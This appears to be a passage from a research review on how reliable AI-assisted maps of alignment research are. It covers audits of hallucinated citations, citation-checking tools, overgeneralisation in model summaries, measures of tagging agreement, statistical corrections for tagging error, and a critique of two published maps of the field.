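By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932 hallucinated references. Rates were markedly higher in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing also tended to have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44).

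The false references were spread thinly across many papers. Papers with some unmatched references, but fewer than one in ten, became much more common, while papers with at least half unmatched increased only slightly outside SSRN. Excluding the few worst papers from a map therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Moderation and journal review don't remove most nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85% of the hallucinated references.

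### A much lower count in medicine

In a 2026 audit in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues also used PubMed Central but looked for individual fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the method. The audit covered about 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a DOI or PubMed number. A reference counted as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team filtered out likely false alarms, partly with a language model, and validated results by hand.

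The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated a much higher level for the same archive, PubMed Central. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, the *Lancet* audit found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% of references implies nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

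The difference is too large to come from a few months' growth. The *Lancet* method can't detect an invented work that has no identifier, and it requires strong evidence for each case. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues includes works without identifiers but depends on the earlier level being a fair baseline. The true figure for biomedicine is probably between the two.

### Searching automatically and checking by hand

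Sakai and colleagues audited three major conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, for 2024 and 2025. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers and kept those that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the ACL family. They then compared each title with four databases, using the formula

similarity = 1 − d/L

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. A reference passed with a score of at least 0.9, so a title of 60 characters could differ by six.

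The researchers checked the remaining 2,950 papers with suspicious references by hand and confirmed their suspicions in 295, or 10%. They did so for 5% of papers with only one suspicious reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

Sakai and colleagues confirmed 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). These are minimums, since the search ignored references to most other journals and conferences. They also reported results by subject for EMNLP 2025, where "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the areas with a higher proportion of affected papers. The area was new that year, and they suggest that qualified reviewers may be hard to find for emerging topics. This is the most direct evidence about AI safety in any of the audits, but it comes from one conference and small numbers.

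Xu and colleagues used a similar method on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. Of the flagged references, 51% were real, 19% were websites, blogs, software and other non-academic sources, and 29% were invalid. Invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers.

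The rate was 1.61% in 2025, but it had already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Many false references therefore have nothing to do with language models. A security paper from 2022, for example, cited a conference paper that does not appear in that conference's proceedings.

To find out what their program had missed, the team checked 400 references it had accepted, and all were real. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.75%, which in 2.2 million references would be more than 16,000 missed cases, compared with the 739 they found.

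### The NeurIPS 2025 finding

GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 hallucinated citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts them in 51 papers, while Ansari counts 53 in GPTZero's table and notes that both numbers appear on the company's page. Either count is about 1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero's own staff confirmed the cases, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. According to Fortune (2026), it says that another conference, ICLR, has hired it to check submissions.

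The organisers replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This defence is fair for a paper whose conclusions rest on its own experiments, but weaker for a literature map, because the references are its data. Naddaf and Quill report that Hosseini and Resnik would treat nonexistent works in reviews and bibliometric studies as data fabrication if the findings depend on them.

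Ansari sorted the 100 citations by their main fault and then gave each one a secondary fault:

| Category | What it means | Main fault | Secondary fault |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Total fabrication | No detail matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A valid link or identifier leads to another work | 4 | 29 |
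| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

The procedure assigned a secondary fault to every citation, so it was almost inevitable that every citation would combine several faults, which Ansari calls a critical finding. Only one person did the coding, and the categories overlap, since a wholly fabricated reference usually has a plausible title. The third row is more useful. It shows that a third of the citations (4 + 29) had an identifier that led to some other real work, so a program that only tests whether links open would have passed them.

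In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a much worse problem at the same conference. They used a tool called RefChecker and found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025. Both audits counted real papers with wrong authors as well as invented works, so their definitions don't obviously explain the difference.

### Why the audits disagree

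| Audit | Papers from 2025 | Share affected |
|---|---|---:|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | about 5% (two or more references) |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | at least 1.6% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | about 1% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.2% |

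The figure for the five publishers comes from a sample of just over 4,000 publications. A commercial tool ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked only the top 100. They found that 65 had at least one invalid reference and 22 had only genuine references, and they could not decide about the other 13. Some of those 13 cases involved regional journals in languages other than English.

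Differences between fields account for some of the spread in the table, but the checking itself can also produce large errors. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) re-examines his own earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about language models could not be traced. When he read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs, he found that none of the 939 citations he had counted as "phantoms" was to a fabricated work. Among other faults, his program had copied stray text into valid DOIs and had extracted no citations from 16 papers.

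The corrected rate was 13 fabricated references in 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine. The first audit had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13 fabricated references, including nine in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

A correct citation can also look faulty because the publisher's data is wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references from computing education papers whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. Most of the mismatches were not hallucinations. The largest group, 229, were correct in the PDF and wrong only in the publisher's extracted data, and another 188 were acceptable variants. Some references were hallucinated, and at the field's main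 symposium these rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### What checking tools catch and miss

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on three documents with 104 references, of which 33 had problems and 71 were sound:

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
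| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The false alarms matter more in ordinary use than in this test, because almost a third of the test references were faulty. Suppose a mapmaker checks 10,000 references and only 1% are faulty. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 97 of the 100 faulty references but also flag about 5,000 sound ones, so only about one in 50 flagged references would be faulty. This estimate is rough because the rates come from just three documents, and many of the errors came from reading PDFs. A mapmaker who already has titles, authors and links in separate fields should get considerably better results.

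GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated citations but reported a significant rate of false positives, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers.

General-purpose language models are also poor at telling valid citations from invalid ones. The Decoder reports that on *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, GPT-5.2 detected many of the fakes but also rejected nearly half of the legitimate citations. Xu and colleagues tested their 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with online search enabled. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The only model to score above 50% labelled nearly every reference invalid. Scores so far below chance suggest that the references were unusually misleading,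 so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

All these tools have trouble with real works that are missing from the databases. This probably affects AI safety more than most fields, because so much of its writing appears on forums and blogs. A tool that searches only academic databases may flag a real Alignment Forum post as invented. Skipping non-academic sources avoids that mistake but also means missing invented posts. This is an inference, since none of these studies tests forum posts separately, but two of them support it. Nearly a fifth of the references that Xu and colleagues had to check by hand were non-academic, and Zhao and colleagues removed such references before counting.

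Citations in a map are fairly simple to check because forum posts have web addresses. A program can open each one and compare the title and author on the page with those in the map. It should report "not found" separately from "does not exist", as İlter did in his second audit, and leave unresolved cases to a person.

### What false references do to a map

An invented work can become an entry in the map if the mapmaker extends the corpus by adding the works that its first papers cite. A search engine may seem to confirm that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and at least two real papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries are becoming more common. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it becomes worse at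 detecting an invented work as more papers cite it.

When citation clusters are built by bibliographic coupling, an invented reference creates a link only if more than one paper cites it. Most invented references are probably harmless in this way, because models seldom invented the same one twice when Xu and colleagues repeated their requests.

Copied errors do more damage. Sixteen papers at three conferences cite AugMix, a robustness paper in Riedel and Deibel's database, under a wrong title, and Google Scholar shows 220 citations to that version. A program that matches titles would treat the two versions as different works and miss the connection between papers that cite the correct title and papers that cite the wrong one. False identifiers cause the opposite error, because a database that matches papers by identifier will record a link to an unrelated paper.

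At the arXiv rate of 0.39%, a citation map of 4,000 papers with 30 references each would include about 470 hallucinated references out of 120,000. That seems too few to move the main clusters, though it could misplace a paper with a short reference list. References that a model writes from memory for the map itself are a much greater danger, with error rates between 14% and 95%.

False references can also shift credit toward prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues matched the authors named in hallucinated arXiv references to real people where they could. These people had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. A map that ranks papers or researchers by citations would therefore slightly overstate the prominence of people who are already well known.

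The same skew appeared among the real references in papers that contained hallucinated ones, where it would matter much more because real references are so numerous. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommend well-known authors, but they call the evidence suggestive. The skew could also come from inexperienced researchers, who may cite famous names without any help from a model. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated references had senior authors who had published 62% less than those of comparable papers. If models do favour well-known authors, a seed set suggested by a model will too, and extending the corpus through citations will spread the skew to the rest of the map.

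## Experiments on summaries and tags of single papers

A map can misdescribe the papers it lists even if it contains no false references. A person or a model has to decide what each paper claims and which topic it belongs to, and a large map requires thousands of these decisions. For the life cycle assessment map, small language models filled in 1,463 entries, seven for each of 209 papers. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the map would contain about 73 errors, and nothing in the map would show readers which entries they were.

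Researchers test a summary by checking whether it claims more than the original text or leaves out something important. They test tags and extracted facts by comparing the model's answers with those of people who have read the same papers.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many of its members it covered, if it used the present tense, or if it recommended an action. They counted all other conclusions as restricted.

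One abstract, for example, reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose and the 26 weeks and added a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion.

These are the shares of generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

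| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

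Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and across the whole experiment it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Lowering the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's word choices less random, cut those odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The probability is 20% for the original abstracts and 89% for LLaMA 3.3, about four and a half times as high. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the abstracts and 0.89/0.11 = 8.1 for LLaMA 3.3, about 32 times as high. The paper's figure of 39 comes from a regression that adjusts for the experimental settings.

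They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. I would be more cautious, because Claude 3.7 generalised in 40% of cases, twice as often as the abstracts, and the difference only just missed statistical significance. ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in 41% of cases, and its difference from the abstracts was just significant.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

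But the measure depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense: 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 for GPT-4 Turbo, 43 for LLaMA 2 and 10 for Claude 2 with the simple prompt. Some of these switches look harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but sees good reasons to be somewhat sceptical of its conclusions.

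The exact rates probably don't apply to AI safety. Machine-learning researchers often write abstracts in the present tense, so many originals would already count as generalised. A better test for a map would be to list the limits stated in each paper, such as which models the researchers tested and whether the setting was artificial, and count how many appear in the summary.

Automatic scores can miss such omissions. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from machine-learning and language-processing papers, scores machine summaries against reference texts, with results of roughly 23% to 29% for shared wording and 87% to 89% for similarity of meaning. Dropping the phrase "in two small models" from a summary would lower either score very little, although it would make the summary's claim much broader.

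Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the models that mapmakers use today overgeneralise less. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret claims about whole categories. It warns that chatbots may summarise findings in ways that the scientists behind them would find "inappropriately broad and misleading". The worry is reasonable, but this comparison can't show how often models write such claims.

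A map might show a very short summary beside each dot. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that such summaries, when written by language models, varied greatly in length, that some repeated text from the models' training data, and that they could be harder to read than the abstracts. The repetition could also make a test misleading, because a model might repeat a good description of a famous paper from memory and still do badly on an obscure forum post.

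### Systems that write from retrieved passages

Grounding should prevent some of these errors. Asai, He and colleagues tested this with OpenScholar, which answers research questions and was presented in *Nature* in February 2026. Ai2, the research institute that built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, describes a collection of 45 million open-access papers and an index of short passages from their full texts (*Now in Nature*, 2026). OpenScholar searches the index, ranks the results, and writes an answer that cites the papers it used. It also assesses its own output to improve it, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press release (2026).

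The team compared OpenScholar with other systems on about 3,000 questions and 250 long answers written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. They also had 16 scientists compare machine answers with human ones. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) gives these results:

| System | Preferred to the human answer |
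|---|---:|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with its own, smaller model | 51% |
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar's retrieval and citation steps | 70% |

The difference between 32% and 70% is the most informative, because both systems use GPT-4o. Retrieval and citation handling apparently made its answers much more useful. The 51% is practically a tie with the human experts.

But a reader may prefer an answer because it is fuller or better organised, even if it misstates a paper. OpenScholar's lead on correctness was much smaller, at 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, another literature tool. The university reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts, while GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of its citations.

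An early version of the system, which used Google search data, sometimes cited papers of little relevance, relied on a single paper, or drew on a random blog post. The team responded by grounding the answers in scientific papers. This makes sense in biomedicine, but for alignment it would exclude the blogs and forums. A model that has misread a passage may also repeat the mistake when it assesses its own answer. The team emphasised that language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

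### Extracting facts from papers

Some maps also record facts about each paper, such as its method or the models it tested. *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence* (Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues, 2025) studied this task in psychology. Eight models extracted 312,329 data points on 186 variables from 2,179 studies, and the team compared them with the data that people had extracted for 22 systematic reviews.

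The models were at least acceptably accurate on every measure for only 35% of the variables, including 12% for which they were excellent. They were unacceptable on every measure for another 20%, and for the remaining 46% their accuracy depended on the measure. (The shares sum to 101% because of rounding.) They did better on a study's context than on the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes.

Accuracy varied most between variables and least between models, so a mapmaker may gain more from choosing and defining variables carefully than from switching models. Accuracy was also higher for reviews that described their variables in more detail, though those reviews may have been easier for other reasons.

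Omissions may be a bigger problem than false entries. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found that all the models they tested had high precision but poor recall when extracting data for meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. Prompts customised for the task raised recall by up to 15%. If the same is true of AI safety papers, most of the techniques listed for a paper would be right but others would be missing, and a search for a missing technique would not find the paper.

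Links to supporting passages are of limited help in catching a model's errors. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, describes a test by Lai and colleagues in which two models judged whether clinical trials were at risk of bias. In 57% of the errors, the model had found the right reasons but drawn the wrong conclusion. In the other 43%, it had missed or misidentified the evidence. Someone who checked only that the cited passage existed and was relevant would accept many of the wrong conclusions drawn from the right reasons.

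The human answers in these tests are not perfect either. A training presentation by Cochrane, an organisation known for its medical reviews, gives error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts data alone. In the user study for *SciDaSynth*, a tool that helps people extract data, individual researchers were less than 90% accurate on simple questions with either of the two systems tested. Some of the models' apparent errors may be human errors, so an evaluator should reread the paper when the model's answer and the human's disagree.

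Machines are so much faster that people will use them anyway. Macnamara points out that Jansen and colleagues' eight models together needed less than an hour for work that would have taken one person more than 6,500 hours. But she also warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer even when it is less accurate than a person's. Human reviewers may catch fewer errors if they see the model's answer first.

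### Agreement between models and human coders

When people and models sort papers into topics, the percentage of matching tags can be misleading. If 5% of papers are about a topic, a program that never uses the tag will agree with a perfect human coder on 95% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) gives the formula

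κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the program that never uses the tag scores 0. The study's authors also argue that models should not have to meet a higher standard than people do, which means that an evaluator needs to know how well two people agree.

This correction can change a study's conclusion. *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (Khraisha, 2023) tested GPT-4 on scientific and other literature in several languages. GPT-4 appeared to match human accuracy on most tasks. After adjustments for chance agreement and for the unequal numbers of relevant and irrelevant texts, its performance was only moderate for data extraction and ranged from none to moderate for most screening. It did better with highly reliable prompts.

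No published test seems to compare a model's topic tags for alignment papers with tags people assigned independently. The nearest evidence is *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and research on AI ethics and safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classified the papers, and a second model, Google's Gemma 4, classified samples of them for comparison.

When the two models filtered papers by their motivation, they agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46. According to the paper, much of this agreement would occur by chance because 77% of papers passed the filter. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.46. If DeepSeek passed 77% of the papers, Gemma must have passed about 90% for chance agreement to be that high. The number of papers that pass this filter would therefore depend noticeably on the choice of model.

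The researchers then reviewed the 131 labels, on 124 papers, where the models disagreed, using only titles and abstracts. They found four errors in identifying papers that name Black communities. All four were papers the study had missed, so the researchers treat their count as a lower bound. But this method can't reveal mistakes that both models made, and some of those could be papers counted wrongly.

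Labels also depend on how a study defines its categories. The study's ethics labels agreed closely with an independent classification by Roytburg and Miller, but its safety category was narrower because theirs included robustness and explainability.

For *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), three AI safety researchers compared two pairs of governance documents on 15 aspects and scored the similarity of each aspect from 0 to 5. The standard deviation of their scores was generally within 1. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 would fall within that limit, even though 2 means "limited consistency" and 4 means "broadly consistent". The researchers worked from text that the paper's system had extracted, and they saw its summaries and comparisons before scoring. This shared material may partly explain their agreement, and they would have had trouble noticing anything the system had left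 out.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) has a cleaner design, but it covers people's requests to chatbots instead of research papers. Two people tagged 100 requests without seeing the model's tags:

| Comparison | Kappa, 7 topics | Kappa, 25 topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| First person and second person | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| First person and model | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Second person and model | 0.61 | 0.57 |

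The model agreed with people a little less than they agreed with each other. The gap was about 0.10 for broad topics and 0.14 for narrow ones, so narrow topics may add more difficulty for the model than for people, but 100 requests are too few to be sure. The study treats this level of error as acceptable because topics are only a background variable in its analysis. A map needs fewer errors because topics are its main content.

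### How tagging errors distort counts

As with the filter for alignment papers on arXiv, precision falls when a topic is rare, and this can greatly inflate the topic's count. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers (5%) are about a topic, and a tagger finds 90% of them (450) but also wrongly tags 5% of the other 9,500 (475). It would report 925 papers, or 9.25%, and more than half of them would be wrongly tagged.

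This tagger labels 95% of the papers correctly and has a kappa of 0.61, the same as the chatbot tagger had for broad topics. Readers can't tell from either number that the tagger reports the topic as almost twice its true size.

If *p* is the true share of papers on the topic, *r* is the tagger's recall, and *f* is the share of irrelevant papers that it wrongly tags, the reported share is

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

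In the example, q = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925. If the topic's real share doubled to 10% of papers and the error rates stayed the same, the reported share would rise by only 46%, to 13.5%.

Errors also shift papers from large topics to small ones. Suppose a map has two topics, with 900 papers in one and 100 in the other, and the tagger puts 5% of each topic's papers in the other. The small topic loses 5 papers but gains 45, so the map shows 140 papers there and 860 in the large topic. A funder looking for neglected work could overlook the small topic because the map overstates its size by 40%.

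### Correcting a count from a hand-checked sample

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

Here, (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true share. To estimate *r* and *f*, someone has to tag a random sample of papers by hand, without seeing the machine's tags. A sample of 400 papers would include only about 20 on the topic, so the estimate of recall would be rough.

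It is often more efficient to sample the papers that the machine tagged and those it didn't tag separately. If *a* is the share of tagged papers that belong and *b* is the share of untagged papers that belong, then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In the example, *a* is 0.486 and *b* is 0.0055, which again gives 0.05. But *a* and *b* change when the topic becomes more or less common, even if the tagger works as before, so they should not be reused for another year. The values of *r* and *f* can be reused if the tagger handles both years' papers equally well.

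The first formula is very sensitive to errors in *f* when a topic is rare. If the true value of *f* is 5% and someone checks 300 irrelevant papers, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. The corrected share would then range from 7.7% down to 2.1%, even if recall were known exactly. An estimate of *f* above 9.25% would produce a negative share, which is impossible. The formula also cannot be used when *r* and *f* are equal, because the tagger then applies the tag equally often to relevant and irrelevant papers.

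If the tagger's error rates change over time, correcting with the original rates can make a trend less accurate. Suppose the topic stays at 5% of papers, but other papers start using its vocabulary and *f* rises from 5% to 8%. The tagger will report 12.1% in the later year instead of 9.25%, a false increase of 31%. If the mapmaker corrects both years with the original error rates, the estimates will be 5% and 8.4%, a false increase of 67%.

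*SciZoom* provides some evidence that a model's performance can change with the date of the papers. On papers from after ChatGPT's release, the older models in the benchmark scored 3.6 and 4.1 points lower in overlap with the original abstracts, while a newer model improved by 2.3 points on summaries of contributions. These scores are for summaries, but the change in papers' wording could affect tagging too.

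Differences between sources cause similar errors. Suppose 5% of papers and 5% of forum posts are about a topic, but the tagger finds 90% of the relevant papers and only 60% of the relevant posts. With *f* at 5% for both, it will tag 9.25% of papers and 7.75% of posts. Correcting both figures with the error rates for papers gives 5% and 3.2%, so the topic will wrongly seem less common on the forums. To avoid this, the mapmaker needs a hand-checked sample for each source in each period. With 300 texts per sample, two sources and five years, that means reading 3,000 texts.

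## Two published maps of alignment research as case studies

Two teams have described their maps of alignment research in enough detail to show which decisions people made and which they left to a program. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the field and then named the parts themselves. For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a team from the research firm Arb Research drew up the divisions by hand and used language models to help sort works into them. Neither team reports error rates from a hand-checked sample, so the evidence of the maps' reliability comes from the teams' methods, their published results and the mistakes that readers found.

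### How the 2022 map got its five groups

Kirchner and colleagues clustered Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers together, using SPECTER embeddings. Forum posts don't always have an abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They ran k-means on the embeddings and used UMAP only to draw the map, so UMAP's distortions could not affect the clusters. They chose k-means over the other algorithms they tried because it was easy to interpret and gave consistent clusters across repeated runs. They used an elbow plot to settle on five clusters.

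To name the groups, they looked at who had written the most texts in each. They then checked the names against word clouds, pictures in which more frequent words are larger. The word clouds are in the paper's appendix, where four of the five groups have different names:

| Texts | Name in the main text | Name in the appendix | Two most prolific authors | Share by top five authors |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|
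| 567 | Agent alignment | Reinforcement learning | Levine, Abbeel | 29% |
| 988 | Alignment foundations | Agent foundations | Armstrong, Garrabrant | 45% |
| 593 | Tool alignment | Language modeling | Steinhardt, Hendrycks | 13% |
| 383 | AI governance | AI governance | Kokotajlo, Dafoe | 18% |
| 670 | Value alignment | Value learning | Armstrong, Byrnes | 25% |

The shares in the last column follow from the paper's author counts. They are upper limits, because an article by two of the five authors counts twice.

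"Agent alignment" here means work on systems that act in an environment and usually learn from rewards. "Tool alignment" is work on systems that only turn an input into an output. "Alignment foundations" is the search for formal concepts that other work could build on. "Value alignment" covers research on human preferences and on keeping AI systems from acting against them.

The sizes of the groups add up to 3,201, but the corpus contains only 2,845 posts and papers. The paper doesn't give a source for the other 356, about one in nine of the clustered texts. The team downloaded the forum posts in March 2022 for the analysis and again in June for the published dataset, but that can't account for the difference, since the earlier download should have been the smaller one.

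### Naming a group after its authors

Prolific authors are a good guide to a group's subject if they wrote most of it. Kirchner and colleagues measured how unequally the texts were spread among authors with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where *n* is the number of authors, *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the numbers of texts by two of them, *x̄* is the average number per author, and the sums run over all pairs, counting each pair twice. If four authors write two texts each, G is 0. If three of them write one text and the fourth writes five, the differences add up to 24, and G is 24/(2 × 16 × 2) = 0.375.

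G was highest in the foundations group, where the five most prolific authors wrote up to 45% of the texts. In the tool alignment group, the top five wrote at most 13%, so inferring the group's subject from those authors ignores at least 87% of its texts. Stuart Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the groups, so his name is of little use for telling them apart.

Kirchner and colleagues found the word clouds "in good agreement with the labels". This is a weak test because they had chosen the labels themselves before judging the agreement. They had also removed eleven terms that were very common in every group, including "agent", "human" and "model". The clouds can't show whether "agent" is more typical of the agent alignment group than of the others, although the plural "agents" stayed in.

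The first group's word cloud includes "reward", "policy", "robot" and "imitation learning". These words fit the appendix's name, "reinforcement learning", at least as well as "agent alignment". The names differ in meaning, since a paper on teaching robots to grasp objects faster is about reinforcement learning even if it has nothing to do with alignment. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the group's most prolific authors, are best known for research on robot learning. Some of the 567 texts may therefore be general work that alignment bibliographies happened to include. If so, a funder who read the group's size as the amount of research on aligning agents would overestimate it. This is an inference from the names and words, and someone would have to read a sample of the texts to confirm it.

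Both names for the third group look doubtful too. "Language modeling" is probably too narrow, because the group's word cloud includes "image", "classifier" and "robustness" as well as "GPT" and "language". "Tool alignment" is out of date. In 2022 the team could treat large language models as the standard example of AI that doesn't act, but companies now run them as agents that carry out long tasks. A newcomer looking for early work on aligning language-model agents would have no reason to open a group called "tool alignment".

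### The case for the five groups

The strongest evidence for the map is that different researchers dominate different groups, even though SPECTER's input did not include authors' names. A random division would have spread each researcher's texts across all five groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, so the embeddings must capture something that differs between researchers' texts.

The map could be separating authors by subject, but it could also be separating them by writing style, by the works they tend to cite (SPECTER's training used citations) or by where they publish. Levine and Abbeel write papers, while Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who are prominent in the foundations group, write mostly on the forum. Any method that could tell papers from posts would partly separate these authors.

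Kirchner and colleagues also note that the foundations group contains much of the oldest work, which agrees with the usual account of how alignment research began. This modestly supports the map, since the algorithm was given no dates. But the field's vocabulary and its main place of publication changed over the same years, and either change could make old texts resemble one another.

They had also changed UMAP's settings. Their picture used 250 neighbours for each text. It stayed much the same with more or fewer neighbours, but became unstable below 40, a range they describe as very small. UMAP's usual default is 15, so a mapmaker who kept it would have been in the unstable range. That would have changed the islands readers see in the picture, but not the five groups, because k-means didn't use the picture.

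### An "unbiased" division

The paper presents its groups as an "unbiased decomposition" of the field. The word "unbiased" is fair in that nobody told the algorithm which topics to find, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the groups don't depend on human choices. People chose the sources, the embedding model, the algorithm and the number of groups. Kirchner and colleagues concede that their choice of five groups was subjective, and that texts with similar meaning may come from different research agendas or use different methods. The second point greatly limits what the map can tell a newcomer, who would naturally assume that a group called "value alignment" contains people working on the same programme.

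The make-up of the corpus also affects where the boundaries fall. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between texts and the centres of their groups, and splitting a large set usually lowers that sum more than splitting a small set with the same spread. About 75% of the texts were forum posts, so we would expect k-means to use more of its five groups to separate posts from each other than to separate papers. Three of the five groups do consist mainly of forum writing. With equal numbers of posts and papers, the same algorithm might have merged two of those three and divided reinforcement learning instead.

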